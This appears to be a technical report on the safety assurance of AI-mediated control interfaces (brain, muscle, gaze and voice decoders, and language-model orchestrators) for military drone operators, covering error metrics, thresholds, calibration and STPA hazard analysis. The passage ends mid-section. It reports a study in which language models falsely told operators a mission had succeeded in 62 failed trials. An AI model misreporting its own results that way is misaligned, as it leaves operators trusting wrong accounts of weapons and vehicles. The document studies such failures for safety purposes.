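# Assurance of AI-mediated control interfaces for military operators

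## What these interfaces are and what assurance has to show

An AI-mediated control interface is a system in which a learned model interprets an operator's signal and issues a command to a machine. The signal can be a spoken word, a glance, a hand movement, the electrical activity of a muscle or of the brain, or an order in ordinary language. Armed forces want such interfaces for soldiers and pilots, whose hands are often busy, and to let one person direct many unmanned vehicles at once. Unlike a push-button, which either closes a circuit or doesn't, a learned model estimates from a noisy signal which command the operator most likely meant, and some of its estimates will be wrong. Assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that the whole system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use despite these errors.

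### From signal to action

An operator on foot might direct four small drones with four commands. "Survey" sends them to search an area the operator marked beforehand. "Hold" makes them stop what they are doing and stay where they are. "Return" brings them back to the launch point. "Engage" starts an attack on a target the operator has already chosen. A command goes to all four drones unless the operator first selects one of them.

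The drones are surveying when people walk into the area, and the operator wants to order "hold". An existing laboratory interface shows how the operator could send that order. *Scientists created a Doctor Octopus-inspired brain interface for controlling robotic arms* (Dolan) describes work by Tianyu Jia, Dario Farina and colleagues in which volunteers chose among four commands for extra robotic arms while their hands were busy with a balancing task. The drone operator's choice has the same form. Small devices vibrate at different spots on the volunteer's own arms, and the volunteer selects a command by attending to its spot and ignoring the others. The attended vibration produces a rise in brain voltage roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds later, known as the P300.

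Electroencephalography (EEG) measures that voltage with electrodes on the scalp. The decoder, the model that maps the signal to a command or to no command, works on short stretches of the recording called decision windows. Here, one window would follow each vibration. If the windows after vibrations at the "hold" spot look most like a P300, the decoder outputs "hold"; if none stands out, it should output no command. The command then reaches a run-time monitor, which checks commands during use and can block or replace them. It might test whether the drones are airborne, or whether the command needs a second confirmation. A radio carries "hold" to the drones, and each autopilot calculates how to stop without hitting the other drones. The operator sees the drones slow down on a display, or feels an acknowledging pulse, or gets nothing for two seconds and has to decide whether to send the order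 again. That feedback shapes the next signal, so it is part of the control system too.

Every step adds delay, and a fault at any step can stop the order from getting through. Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026) reports that the young company's founder has spent months testing a portable EEG interface with users in Ukraine. Under radio jamming, the company's headset can keep working normally while the link to the drone fails, as TecnoAndroid's *Cerebionics, l’interfaccia cervello-macchina senza impianti* explains.

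### Kinds of interface

Speech has the longest military history of these signals. Some voice systems need a template of each user's voice that must be loaded before use, while others are meant to respond to any speaker. Some require a pause between words, and others accept speech at a normal pace. With a fixed list of words, the decoder must either match a sound to a word on the list or reject the sound.

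A plain-language interface must also turn words into tasks, and the operator can phrase an order in any number of ways. In these interfaces, the decoder usually sits inside an orchestrator, software that turns one operator's order into tasks for several unmanned vehicles. The order "Keep two of them over the road and bring the others home" contains a "hold" and a "return", but it doesn't specify which vehicles should stay. The software must choose them itself, so it can recognize every word correctly and still send the wrong ones home.

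Gaze interfaces track the eyes with a camera. Because people look at things without wanting to act on them, the designer needs an extra sign, such as a long stare or a blink, to mark a look as a command. Gesture interfaces read the hand through a camera or a sensor glove. Agnessa Pedersen, who founded Cerebionics, began with gloves that sensed how the fingers bent, but told Tech.eu that she gave them up because intent comes slightly before execution. Muscle interfaces use electrodes on the skin to pick up the electrical activity that drives a movement. Meta already sells one to consumers, a wristband that controls its augmented-reality glasses.

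A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures and decodes brain activity. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025) sorts the devices by how far they enter the body: electrodes in or on the brain, partially invasive implants placed near the brain through minor surgery or a catheter, and non-invasive sensors outside the skull. Implants give a more precise signal, but fewer than 200 people worldwide have one, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*, which relayed the Financial Times in September 2026. The article also reports that the skull weakens the signals and that non-invasive devices are not yet sensitive enough to turn thoughts into reliable commands.

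What the electrodes detect helps reconcile that verdict with the four-command experiment. The P300 interface detects which vibration a person is attending to, so it does not have to identify the thought "hold" in the brain. Other non-invasive interfaces rely on imagined movement, which makes them poorly suited to a soldier who is climbing a wall. Dolan explains that imagining one movement while making another produces overlapping activity in the brain's motor regions, so scalp sensors struggle to separate several commands from the wearer's own motion. The P300 result also has limits. After three days of practice, the difference in accuracy between moving both hands and sitting still was no longer statistically significant, but that does not show that the two are equal. The task, balancing an object in a laboratory, was also only mild exercise.

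All of these take deliberate commands, but other devices only estimate the wearer's state. Military Times reports that the US Air Force and the company Neurable have a $1.2 million project to find out whether EEG headsets can track fatigue and mental performance. Neurable's consumer headphones compare the wearer's brainwaves with patterns recorded while people did tasks quickly and accurately or slowly and badly, and suggest a break when attention seems to flag. A wrong estimate can lead to an unneeded rest or a missed one, but it doesn't move a vehicle. This distinction holds only while the estimate is advisory. If software used a fatigue score to take two of the four drones away from the operator, the headset would become a control input and would need assurance as one.

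### What is in service and what has only flown once

Voice input is in service on the Eurofighter Typhoon, the F-35, the Rafale and the Gripen, usually as an alternative to switches on the throttle and stick. The US Air Force wanted voice control in the F-22 but dropped the idea because of the technical risk. In the mid-2000s, researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory tested voice input with twelve pilots in a simulator and found that the hardware worked well but that voice took more time than the existing controls. They asked for simpler syntax, better recognition and faster response.

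The public record on brain interfaces consists of research programmes, demonstrations and company claims. The largest American effort was the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 2018 to build an interface that needs no surgery. In ASIS International's *Thought-Controlled Drones*, DARPA's Al Emondi names the control of unmanned aircraft among its uses. The early work was far from that goal. MIT Technology Review describes researchers stimulating slices of mouse brain in a dish and planning to do so through a material that mimics the human skull. Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED*, which sensationalises the facts it reports, describes a four-year programme with three phases and six research teams. DARPA now lists N3 as complete. Its last progress update said that a team in the third phase had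 begun tests on people, but the outcome is unknown.

Years before that, people had steered several aircraft with some help from brain signals. Mobility Engineering's *Drone Control* describes how Panagiotis Artemiadis at Arizona State University had one operator guide three drones in 2016, using a joystick and an EEG cap. At DARPA's 60th-anniversary event, Justin Sanchez, who directed its biological technologies office, said that brain signals could command three types of aircraft at once, according to The Sociable.

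On 10 February 2026 Alona Barnea, who heads neurotechnology work at Israel's defence ministry, told a conference in Tel Aviv that her team was working on using the brain to communicate with drones. She said a commander should be able to give an order without letting go of a weapon, through "eye movement, hand motion, or even brain activity alone". The quotation comes from an opinion column in The Jerusalem Post, and Semana carries the same words. The columnist also promises reaction times cut from seconds to milliseconds and "digital twins" that predict a commander's intent before the commander has expressed it, but gives no data for either claim. In Ynetnews' *Flying drones with your eyes*, an interview with Barnea, the twins are replicas of senior commanders that soldiers could consult by chatbot, and they would not control a drone. Ynetnews also reports that the ministry is testing mind-controlled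 drones, but neither account gives a result.

In the most recent public flight, in Manchester in late September 2026, an operator directed three small commercial drones using a headband whose dry pins read activity over the visual cortex. NeuroDoctrine, a company founded the same year, staged the flight at its own two-day summit. The fullest account is Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026), from a site that writes for investors. The operator triggered pre-programmed tasks and left the flying to the drones' own software, much as the operator with four commands would.

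On its website NeuroDoctrine claims 98% accuracy, a delay of under 300 milliseconds and more than 500 systems per operator. It has published no test data or sample size for these claims, and hasn't said how many people have used the headband. The 98% can't be interpreted without this information, since it could refer to commands or to decision windows, and to one practised operator or to fifty. The founder estimates that user calibration, which fits the decoder to one person's signals, takes about six hours. The company also hasn't said whether the method relies on flickering visual targets, which would require the operator to keep looking at a display. The flight is good evidence that the chain from scalp to drone can work on a given day in a courtyard, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the chain fails.

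### The orchestrator challenge

Plain-language command has much more funding. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) wants an orchestrator that translates a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution", across vehicles from different makers. Vendors work through increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they fail one. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asked for orders in plain language instead of menus. He also insisted that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. This requirement applies to the feedback step and is harder to test than whether the drones moved.

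OpenAI has a limited role in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. Two of the selected bids included the open version of an OpenAI model, according to unnamed people cited in *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. They said the model would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority. OpenAI submitted no bid of its own, and its spokesperson called its involvement cursory. In one bid, led by Applied Intuition, Noda AI supplies the software that controls the drones.

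Restricting a model to translation limits what it can do, and some defence officials told the reporter that it would be important to keep that restriction. But translation is the decoder's job, so a model restricted to it can make decoding errors. The Pentagon's sample order was "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", where a USV is an unmanned surface vessel. A model with no authority over any vessel can still turn 5 into 50, or east into west, and the systems downstream will carry out the mistaken order. The consequences grow as the contest moves from software alone to live vehicles, then to sharing information about targets, and finally to what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination".

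On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the announcement and names no vendor and no test figure. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and looked at whether they lightened the operator's workload. The Department will publish results when the challenge is complete. Bloomberg's sources had described a six-month competition, but it was still running ten months after the launch, with no public figure for how often an orchestrator misread an order.

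### Reliable, safe, verified, validated

Even if those figures existed and were excellent, they would mainly describe reliability, meaning how consistently a component or system does what its specification requires, in stated conditions and over a stated time. A reliable decoder outputs "hold" when the operator means "hold", and outputs nothing when the operator intends no command. Safety, by contrast, is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm. It is a property of the whole system in its setting, including the drones, the radio, the operator and anyone below.

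Verification checks whether the system meets its written requirements. If one requires the drones to begin to hold within two seconds of the order, engineers can run a few hundred trials and time the response. Validation checks whether the system, including its requirements, suits its real use. A drone diving at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in those two seconds. If the operator typically notices a bystander when the drone is 30 metres away, the system passes verification but fails validation, and improving the decoder's accuracy will not help. Assurance draws on both and usually produces an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

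A system can be unsafe even if its decoder is reliable. The decoder may correctly read the order "return", but the drones then fly straight home through a helicopter's approach path. The operator may believe only one drone is selected while the software still has all four selected, so a correctly decoded "engage" makes four drones attack. Both count as successes in a log of decoder performance. Jamming may also cut the link just after "engage", so that a correctly decoded "hold" never arrives. What the drones do next depends on the safe state their designers chose, which is the condition a machine should enter when a command is doubtful or the interface fails.

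A decoder that rejects uncertain signals can cause harm. TecnoAndroid reports that Cerebionics has built its interface not to act when confidence is low. This is an obvious precaution for an "engage" command, but if the decoder rejects a "hold" command during an attack, the attack continues. A developer could make accepted commands more accurate by having the decoder reject every doubtful signal, but this would also make "hold", the one command that protects bystanders, less likely to work.

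Conversely, a mediocre decoder may be good enough if "survey" is the only command it can issue, the area is empty and the operator can try again. A commander could sensibly accept a headset for that job and refuse it, with the same test results, for "engage" over a village.

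## How a decoder turns a signal into a command, and how its errors are counted

Someone has to measure how often a headset gets commands wrong before a commander can decide which jobs to use it for. A decoder makes thousands of decisions an hour, most of them while the operator is not trying to send a command. Many accuracy tests cover only the times when a person is trying to send one.

### From a signal to a command, or to none

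Meta's muscle-sensing wristband is a good example to follow because the company's Reality Labs published its method in detail. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, *Nature*, 2025) describes a decoder that recognises finger pinches, thumb taps and thumb swipes. The drone operator could use a different gesture for each of the four commands.

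The band measures voltage on 16 channels, 2,000 times a second. The first step is to filter out everything slower than 40 cycles per second, which reduces the false signals that movement causes. EEG decoders use slower activity. In *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, for example, Kim and Parker Jones (2025) keep activity from 8 to 30 cycles per second to decode imagined movements.

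Feature extraction then reduces the filtered signal to quantities that differ from one command to another. For handwriting, Meta's software calculates how the channels vary together in six frequency ranges, which turns each 80 milliseconds of signal into 384 numbers. For finger gestures, the neural network learns its own features from the filtered signal.

The network then classifies the signal. Two hundred times a second, it gives a probability for each of nine events (a pinch counts as two, a press and a release). These probabilities are independent, so all nine can be close to zero. The software registers a gesture only when one rises above a threshold, which was 0.5 in the live tests.

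The EEG decoders that Kim and Parker Jones tested divide 100% among four imagined movements, so at least one movement always gets 25% or more, even when the wearer is imagining none of them. Such a decoder can issue no command only if a later step rejects the result when the highest share is too low.

Meta's software also usually drops the second of two gestures detected within 50 milliseconds, and it ignores a release that doesn't follow a press. About a third of the training recordings show people doing something else, such as typing or snapping their fingers, so the network had many examples of movement that should produce no command. Soldiers would make other movements, such as crawling or reloading, and a decoder that was never trained on these may well detect a "hold" when a soldier makes them.

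### What a language model has to fill in

A pinch gesture can stand for one fixed command, but an order such as "hold at the tree line for ten seconds" requires the software to work out which drones should hold, at which tree line, how high, and when the ten seconds start.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns an order into drone commands. The model receives the order and a list of 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a coordinate. It picks a function, fills in the values, gets back the result and picks the next function, until it declares the mission complete. It can therefore pick the wrong function, fill in a wrong value, call functions in the wrong order, or wrongly declare the mission complete.

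A correct number can still produce the wrong command, because drone software measures height from sea level, from the launch point, or downwards as a negative number. Ramos Silva and Burke report five cases in their own code where mixing these up turned "20 m above home" into an order to fly underground.

A language model also has no equivalent of the wristband's threshold. It can return a question or a refusal, but its function calls normally don't include an estimate of how likely they are to match what the operator meant. Software can sometimes extract the probability the model assigned to each word, but this mostly measures how predictable the wording was. A model can assign near certainty to "drone 3" when the operator meant drone 2.

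### Counting the errors

Errors that occur while the operator wants a command need a different denominator from errors that occur while the operator wants none.

| Measure | Formula | With the four drones |
|---|---|---|
| False activation rate | Idle windows with a command ÷ all idle windows | The operator scratches an ear and the drones return |
| Missed command rate | Intended commands with no output ÷ all intended commands | The operator orders "hold" and the drones keep flying |
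| Substitution rate | Intended commands with a different output ÷ all intended commands | The operator orders "hold" and the drones return |
| Latency | Time of the output − time the operator began to signal | "Hold" arrives two seconds late |

Every intended command is either decoded correctly, missed, or replaced by a different command, which is a substitution. False activations are counted separately because they occur when the operator intended no command. With a language model, sending the right command to the wrong vehicle or place also counts as a substitution.

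An average substitution rate doesn't show which commands the decoder confuses. In Meta's live test, 24 people who were new to the task used gestures to move a character around a grid. Depending on the gesture, 89% to 95% of the detected gestures matched the expected one. The least accurate was the index-finger hold, which the decoder classified as a middle-finger hold 5.7% of the time. If those two gestures meant "hold" and "engage", this confusion would matter more than all the others together. The decoder hardly ever confused upward and downward thumb swipes, so a designer could assign the two commands to those instead.

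These percentages leave out gestures that produced no output, because they are shares of detected gestures. They also largely leave out false activations during idle time, because the game prompted one gesture after another. But some of the confusions were the players' own mistakes, since people using an ordinary game controller made them too. The wristband players completed a median of 0.88 gestures a second, compared with 1.45 for a separate group of 23 people using the controller.

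A decoder's error rate can vary widely with the formula used to calculate it. Kaifosh and Reardon use two measures for recorded data. Their false-negative rate counts every prompted gesture that the decoder missed or misidentified. Their classification error rate excludes prompted gestures with no matching detection, partly because the participant may not have made the gesture. If a decoder detects 80 of 100 prompted gestures and identifies 76 correctly, the false-negative rate is 24% and the classification error rate is 5%. Neither measure counts gestures detected without a prompt.

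Latency figures also need careful reading. If a decoder needs a full one-second window of signal and its windows don't overlap, a command that begins just after a window opens may take nearly two seconds to be decoded. Overlapping windows shorten the wait but give the decoder more chances per hour to make an error. Kim and Parker Jones report a latency of less than a millisecond from EEG input to action. That figure can't include the time it takes to record the signal, because one cycle of an 8 Hz brain rhythm lasts 125 milliseconds.

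### Why 98% can mean 72 false activations an hour

Suppose the drone operator's decoder works on one-second windows and detects 98% of the "engage" commands the operator intends. It also outputs "engage" by mistake in 2% of idle windows. The operator intends "engage" in one window out of 1,000. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

An hour has 3,600 windows. The operator intends "engage" in 3.6 of them on average, and the decoder detects about 3.5 of those. The other 3,596 windows are idle, and the decoder misreads 2% of them, about 72, as "engage". It therefore outputs "engage" roughly 75 times an hour, and only 4.7% of those outputs are intended.

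The general formula is Bayes' rule:

share of outputs that are intended = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false activation rate per idle window, and p is the share of windows in which the operator intends the command. With d = 0.98, f = 0.02 and p = 0.001, the result is 0.047, meaning that fewer than 5% of activations are intended. Because p is so small, the result depends mainly on f. Raising the detection rate from 98% to 100% would increase the result only to 0.048.

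The example assumes that every false activation comes out as "engage". If they were spread evenly over the four commands, there would be 18 false "engage" outputs an hour, and 16% of all "engage" outputs would be intended. In practice, false activations probably also come in bursts, for instance while the operator is running, so an hourly average can hide a minute with many of them. Asking the operator to confirm would stop many false activations before they reached the drones, but it would take time.

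A company could truthfully describe this decoder as 98% accurate, since it is right in 98% of both command and idle windows. But a decoder that never output anything would be right in 99.9% of all windows. A 98% figure could also come from a test in which a person sends one of four commands on cue and the decoder identifies which one. Such a test has no idle windows, so it can't measure the false activation rate. Or the developer may have left out the trials that the decoder rejected. NeuroDoctrine's 98% could have been produced in any of these ways.

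### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false activations but more missed commands. The number of additional misses depends on how far apart the decoder's scores are for idle and intended windows. The next table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the example's 98% and 2%.

| Threshold | False activations per hour | Intended commands detected | Share of outputs that are intended |
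|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 72 | 98% | 4.7% |
| Higher | 3.6 | 85% | 46% |
| Much higher | 0.04 (one in 28 hours) | 44% | 98% |

At the highest setting, nearly every "engage" the decoder sends is intended, but the operator has to try more than twice on average to send one. That might be tolerable for "engage", but it would be dreadful for "hold".

This is why each command should have its own threshold. If a false command does harm F and a missed one does harm M, issuing the command does less expected harm than withholding it when the probability that the operator intends it is above F ÷ (F + M). If a commander judges a false "engage" to be 999 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for "engage" is 99.9%. If missing a "hold" is nine times as bad as an unwanted one, the threshold for "hold" is 10%. Engineers shouldn't be left to choose these weights alone.

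Meta's team used one threshold for all gestures, which is reasonable for a game. The threshold was 0.35 for recorded data, after a search for the best value, and 0.5 in the live test. The error rates on recorded data were therefore measured at a different threshold from the one people used.

### Whether the confidence figure means anything

The threshold formula works only if the decoder's confidence matches how often it is right, a property known as confidence calibration. In windows where a well-calibrated decoder gives "hold" a probability of 90%, the operator wants "hold" nine times out of ten. Testers measure calibration by sorting the outputs into bins by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin, so zero is the best possible score.

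Kim and Parker Jones found gaps between 0.22 and 0.41 in four EEG decoders. The worst decoder averaged 73% confidence but was right 30% of the time. No threshold made these decoders usable. The settings the paper calls safety-optimal blocked 68% to 87% of all trials.

The paper's "safety rate" can be high even when the software blocks most commands, because it counts a trial as a success if the software blocks a wrong command or lets a right one through. For a decoder that is right 27% of the time, blocking everything would score 73%, while the best confidence threshold scored 70%. The paper's full monitor, which adds other checks, scored 94% to 97%, but most of its successes are also blocked commands.

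A decoder's confidence scores can be accurate in the laboratory but wrong in the field if operators use commands at different rates there. Suppose a quarter of the trials in a test are "engage" and the decoder is perfectly calibrated for that test. In the field, the operator intends "engage" in one of every 1,000 windows. Other things being equal, an "engage" output that had a 90% chance of being correct in the test has about a 2.6% chance in the field. A developer can correct for this, but only by estimating how often operators will use each command in the field.

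### Fitting a decoder to one person, and keeping it fitted

The same gesture produces different signals in different people, and in the same person from one day to the next. To measure the problem, Kaifosh and Reardon trained a separate gesture decoder for each of 100 people and tested it on a session left out of training. Each decoder improved with more data from the person it was trained on but did much worse on other people. For 98 of the 100 people, the decoder trained on their own data performed best.

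One remedy is to calibrate the system to its user, but calibrating once may not be enough. Nexithon Technologies lists Arizona State University's 2016 brain-controlled robots as needing calibration every day, and a 2023 headset from the University of Technology Sydney as needing it every session.

Meta's remedy was to train its gesture decoder on 4,800 participants. The decoder then worked for 24 newcomers without calibration, although all of them had a practice round and some needed coaching. This is the strongest published evidence in this report that a unit could hand an interface to a new operator and have it work within minutes. But the newcomers were playing a game in a controlled setting, and none of them wore gloves or carried a load.

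Calibrating such a decoder to its user can still help. With Meta's best handwriting decoder, 20 minutes of a person's own data reduced errors for 88% of the 40 people tested, and those with the worst results tended to gain most. The same adjustment usually made the decoder worse for everyone else, raising their errors by about 9% on average. Two soldiers who accidentally swapped wristbands might each do worse than with an uncalibrated decoder, so the software would have to identify the wearer.

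A fitted decoder becomes less accurate over time because the signal drifts as electrodes shift, skin sweats and people tire. Kim and Parker Jones split their data in the order it was recorded, using 5,184 trials from public recordings of nine people who imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue. *Review of the BCI Competition IV*, which describes the recordings, reports that each person came in on two different days and imagined the movements on cue. The four decoders were right in 51% to 59% of the trials used to check them during development, but in 27% to 46% of trials in the final test, where guessing would give 25%.

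Kim and Parker Jones attribute the fall to changing signals, fatigue and noise. That may well be the main cause, but the decoders could also have fitted their training data too closely. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and it includes very few people, only nine. Other recordings suit the question better. *A large EEG dataset for studying cross-session variability in motor imagery* covers 25 people, each recorded in five sessions two or three days apart, so a researcher can train a decoder on the first session and test it on the next four.

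EEG decoders can do better than those nine people's results suggest. *A multi-day and high-quality EEG dataset for motor imagery brain-computer interface* (2025) covers 62 people over three sessions and reports an average accuracy of 85% when a decoder chose between two imagined or attempted actions, and 77% with three. These averages don't show how accurate a decoder calibrated on Monday will be for a particular operator on Thursday. If drift lowers accuracy while the decoder's confidence stays high, a confidence threshold chosen on Monday will let through more wrong commands later in the week, and the decoder's output won't show the increase.

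### Whether the right action followed

The standard score for speech is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning of an order. The Pentagon's sample order, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", has seven words. If the decoder outputs "west" instead of "east", the rate is 14%, although the order now sends the boats in the opposite direction. Adding "the" twice and "to" once gives a rate of 43% without changing the order's meaning. The rate also excludes errors made after transcription, so the orchestrator may send only half the boats even when the word error rate is zero.

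An order can also go wrong in any of its parts. If the software gets the command, vehicle, place and time each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole order right about 92% of the time.

Success rates for whole missions are a more relevant measure, but they depend on what the testers check. Ramos Silva and Burke gave eleven commercial models ten written orders and judged the results from flight records. One order was to climb to 20 metres, hold for about ten seconds and land. All 110 simulated flights passed because the scoring checked the height and the landing but not the hold time. When the researchers measured the hold times, they ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 flights had held for between eight and twelve seconds. On real aircraft, none of nine flights came within two seconds of the requested time.

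The models had no clock and no wait function, so they could let time pass only by repeatedly checking the drone's status. How long the drone held depended on how often the model checked and how slowly it responded. An operator who had seen only the pass rate would have expected the drone to hold for ten seconds. A model with a timer would probably do far better, and the researchers recommend adding one.

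On the six ordinary tasks in the main simulation, the models succeeded 76% to 100% of the time with one type of autopilot and 60% to 100% with another. Each model tried each task only five times per autopilot, so the gaps between models mean little. Across the whole study, which also included real flights and some other models, 123 of 1,037 trials failed. That total includes two tasks that a model passed by not flying at all, so the 88% success rate is not the share of orders that led to the right action.

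In 62 of the 123 failures, the model reported success to the operator. One such message said "MISSION COMPLETE" and also gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point. In 30 of the 62 cases, the model was repeating a success message from the researchers' server. In 20 of those 30, the server's message meant only that the drone had accepted a movement command, but the model treated it as confirmation that the drone had arrived. Whatever the source of the error, the operator is told that the task succeeded when the drone is in the wrong place.

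Earlier work with an openly available model did much worse. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) reports a best mission success rate of 40% in simulation, and that success rose with the share of the language model's commands that were valid. A command counts as valid if the drone can carry it out, even if it is the wrong command.

Newer benchmarks have gaps too. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) counts an episode as a success if any drone declares arrival while close to the target and able to see it. A wrong declaration earlier in the episode doesn't lower that score. That may be fair for a search, since a drone found the target in the end. But if the declaration triggered "engage", the first wrong one would already have started an attack.

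## How interface failures arise and become hazards

It helps to sort interface failures by where they start, because failures that look the same in a log can need different remedies. A missed "hold" command leaves the same gap whether an electrode came loose, the operator was exhausted or the radio was slow, but a better electrode would not help an exhausted operator. Jamming and other hostile acts can produce the same symptoms, though most failures happen without them.

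### Where failures start

Some failures start at the sensor. Brain activity produces only tens of microvolts at the scalp, and a blink or a clenched jaw can produce more. Sweat changes the contact between electrode and skin, and can connect neighbouring electrodes. Meta's wristband filters out slow signals to reduce interference from movement, but an EEG decoder can't do the same, because the brain activity it needs is slow too. Acceleration in a hard turn can shift a pilot's helmet and the eye tracker inside it, and changes how the pilot breathes and speaks.

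The microphone picks up rotor noise along with the operator's voice. The noise also makes the operator talk louder and stretch the vowels to be heard (the Lombard effect). The words then no longer sound like the ones the operator recorded in a quiet room.

Less is known about how much these conditions reduce accuracy. The four-command experiment and Meta's live tests both took place in mild, controlled conditions, so neither gives an error rate for a soldier who is frightened and out of breath.

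Other failures start with the operator. A P300 tends to weaken when attention lapses, so a tired operator trying to select "hold" may produce a signal too weak for the decoder to detect. A gaze interface may make the opposite error and treat an ordinary look as a selection, which designers call the Midas touch.

An operator can also lose track of the mode. For example, an operator might select drone 3 and order "engage" a minute later. If the software cancels a selection after 30 seconds without a command, the order goes to all four drones.

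Missing feedback can change how people give a command. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Similarly, a drone operator who feels no acknowledging pulse after "hold" may pinch more tightly or shout, producing a signal unlike any in the calibration session.

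Even when an alert operator produces a clean signal, the decoder can fail if that signal is unlike the examples it was trained on. Many decoders then choose whichever command the signal most resembles, sometimes with high confidence. Faulty training data can cause opposite kinds of harm. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) studied AI aids for air and missile defence in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. In their scenario of a ship defending itself, bad training data could let a hostile attack through or lead to an attack on something that isn't hostile.

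Natural-language commands add failures that a fixed set of gestures doesn't have. "Hold the one by the bridge" is ambiguous when two drones are near the bridge, and a language model may pick one without prompting the operator to clarify. It may also invent a missing detail. If the operator says "engage the truck" and nobody has marked a truck, the attack function still requires a position, and the model may reuse the one from the previous order.

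Finally, an order that was right when the operator gave it can be wrong by the time the drones carry it out. If "engage" refers to a point on the map and the target drives off during a delay, the drones will attack whatever is there when they strike.

The harm a failure can do depends on the circumstances, so an engineer can't judge it from the failure's origin alone. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The signals might have been harmless if the engineers hadn't started that part of the software early to spread out the processor's work. Similarly, a false "hold" wastes a little battery over an empty field but can cause a collision in a helicopter's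 approach path.

### Working backwards from harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding situations in which a command, or the lack of one, leads to harm.

The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the four drones, the losses might be the death of a bystander or a friendly soldier, and the destruction of an aircraft. Three hazards could lead to these losses:

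- H-1: A drone attacks a person or object that the operator does not want to attack.
- H-2: A drone is where it can hit a person, an aircraft or the ground.
- H-3: The operator's unit stays exposed to a threat that the drones should have stopped.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The operator commands the interface, the interface commands the autopilots, and the autopilots control the motors and weapons. Feedback reaches the operator through the display and the acknowledging pulse. Thomas (2020), a set of teaching slides, also includes operations management in the diagram. For the drones, that could be the officer who decides which commands a unit may use.

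In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. Applied to what the interface sends to the drones, they give entries like these:

| Kind | "Engage" | "Hold" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No "engage" while an armed vehicle approaches the operator's unit (H-3) | No "hold" while the drones are attacking and people walk into the target area (H-1) |
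| Given wrongly | "Engage" while the operator is only looking at the target (H-1) | "Hold" while the drones are crossing a helicopter's approach path (H-2) |
| Wrong time or order | "Engage" after the target has driven off and a bus has taken its place (H-1) | "Hold" after a drone has passed the last point where it can break off (H-1) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The attack signal continues after the operator has let go (H-1) | "Hold" expires while people are still in the target area (H-1) |

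Each entry has to describe the real situation that makes the command dangerous. "The interface sends 'engage' when it wrongly registers a pinch" is a poor entry because it gives only a cause, and "The interface sends 'engage' and kills a bystander" is poor because it gives only the result.

A missed command can be as dangerous as a false one. If the decoder misses "engage", the lack of output is usually safe, but not when the unit is under attack. A missed "hold" is dangerous mainly during an attack, and the decoder's missed command rate doesn't show when the misses occur.

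Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to check the size and direction of a command given wrongly. A bare "hold" has neither, but "hold 20 metres above the launch point" can specify the wrong height, and "engage with drone 3" can specify the wrong drone. The analysis of an orchestrator therefore needs many more entries than that of a headset with four fixed commands.

Two correctly decoded commands can be dangerous if they arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the operator orders "engage", then sees a child and orders "hold". The radio loses the first message and resends it after the second, so the drones receive "hold" and then "engage", and they attack.

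A command can stop too soon or continue too long only if it has a duration. If "engage" is a single message that starts an attack, the analyst marks this kind of failure as not applicable and treats an overlong attack as a missing or late "hold". But Meta's wristband detects the press and release of a pinch separately, so a designer could require the operator to keep pinching throughout the attack. Letting go would then stop the drones without a separate "hold", but one missed release would keep the attack going, and one falsely detected release would stop it halfway and may leave the unit exposed.

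Every design determines how long drones stay in place after a "hold" command. If the command expires after a fixed time, the drones may resume an attack that the operator thought was over. If it never expires, they may hover until they no longer have enough battery to get home.

### Finding the causes

The fourth step looks for ways in which each unsafe action could come about. Take the missing "hold" during an attack. Leveson and Thomas list four general reasons why a controller, human or software, might act unsafely. With the drones, they could look like this:

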